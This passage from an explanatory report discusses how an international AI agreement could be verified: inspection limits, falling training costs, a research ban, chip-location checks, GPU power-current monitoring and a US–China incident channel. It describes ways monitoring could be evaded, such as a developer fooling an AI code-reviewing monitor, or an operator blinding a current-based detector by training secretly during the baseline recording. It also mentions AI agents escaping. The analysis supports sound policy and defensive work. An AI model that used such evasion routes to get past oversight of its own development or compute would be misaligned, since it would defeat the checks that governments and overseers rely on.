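Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Their draft forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, but a Chinese expert who had read an American company's training code would remember the important parts.

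The main proposal is for inspectors to collect less information. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood outside former missile factories and could weigh or x-ray vehicles as they left, but could not go inside the factories. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from its perimeter, though Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough by itself. Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations. Both sides would then have to trust that system, which a developer might fool.

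The draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at military and intelligence sites, where a state could most easily hide a project. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could undermine the agreement if members thought it unfair.

### Better algorithms and other weak points

Scher and colleagues believe the plan they wrote in 2025 would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it then, but they expect it to become less so each year as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in three years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside declared facilities, could do that much computing in 27 days. A single discovery can also speed up the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the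 design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

Their answer is the research ban, which they think governments could verify because few people can do the work, an estimated thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that if governments made the work a crime, effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative. The argument is reasonable for companies, which need investors and staff who can talk about their jobs, but weaker for a government that runs the research itself and can order its scientists to keep quiet.

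Existing models are the other difficulty, because inspectors can tell training from ordinary use more easily than they can tell whether a finished model is doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance such research much. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, its models were leading about a quarter of its research and development. A verification scheme designed now would have to monitor what models are asked to do as well as what companies train, which would intrude much more on customers' privacy.

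### How ready the tools were in 2026

Checks on the location and ownership of chips were the closest to being ready for use. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to check where chips are, who has them and what they are for, all of which could start within about a year. They wrote for American officials enforcing export controls, but say the same methods could help monitor future international agreements.

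Checks on what chips compute were still at the laboratory stage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during its normal permitted work. A program trained only on these recordings flagged anything different. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

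The result is promising but far from a working inspection system. Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test against an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector. An operator who secretly trained a model during the initial recording could blind the monitor without setting off any alarm. Inspectors would also need access to the operator's machines, so a rival could not use the method without the operator's cooperation. At the measured rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once, but nobody appears to have tested that.

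*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves an entire cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the machines did, but someone would still have to judge whether that activity was allowed.

Monitoring built into AI chips could eventually replace many inspection visits. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring that could withstand tampering by a capable state, and more time to install it. Until then, their draft agreement relies on on-site inspectors or on keeping the chips switched off.

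### What the US–China channel could reveal

Washington and Beijing could use the AI incident channel they agreed on in September to warn each other that an agent had escaped or that an attack was accidental. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Such a warning might also reveal that a laboratory had a more capable system than its rivals thought.

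Incident reporting would not reveal a secret project that was going well, because there would be no incident to report. A government running a secret project would also have good reason to hide its accidents. Officials can't report incidents that companies haven't noticed, as in the first days after the Hugging Face attack.

The channel could be more useful for asking questions. If American satellites found an undeclared data centre in Inner Mongolia, Washington could ask what it was for before assuming the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission in 1972 to discuss similar doubts about their missile agreements, but those agreements set limits against which they could check the answers. The 2026 channel comes with no agreed limit. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift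 toward global governance", a position that leaves little room for foreign inspectors.
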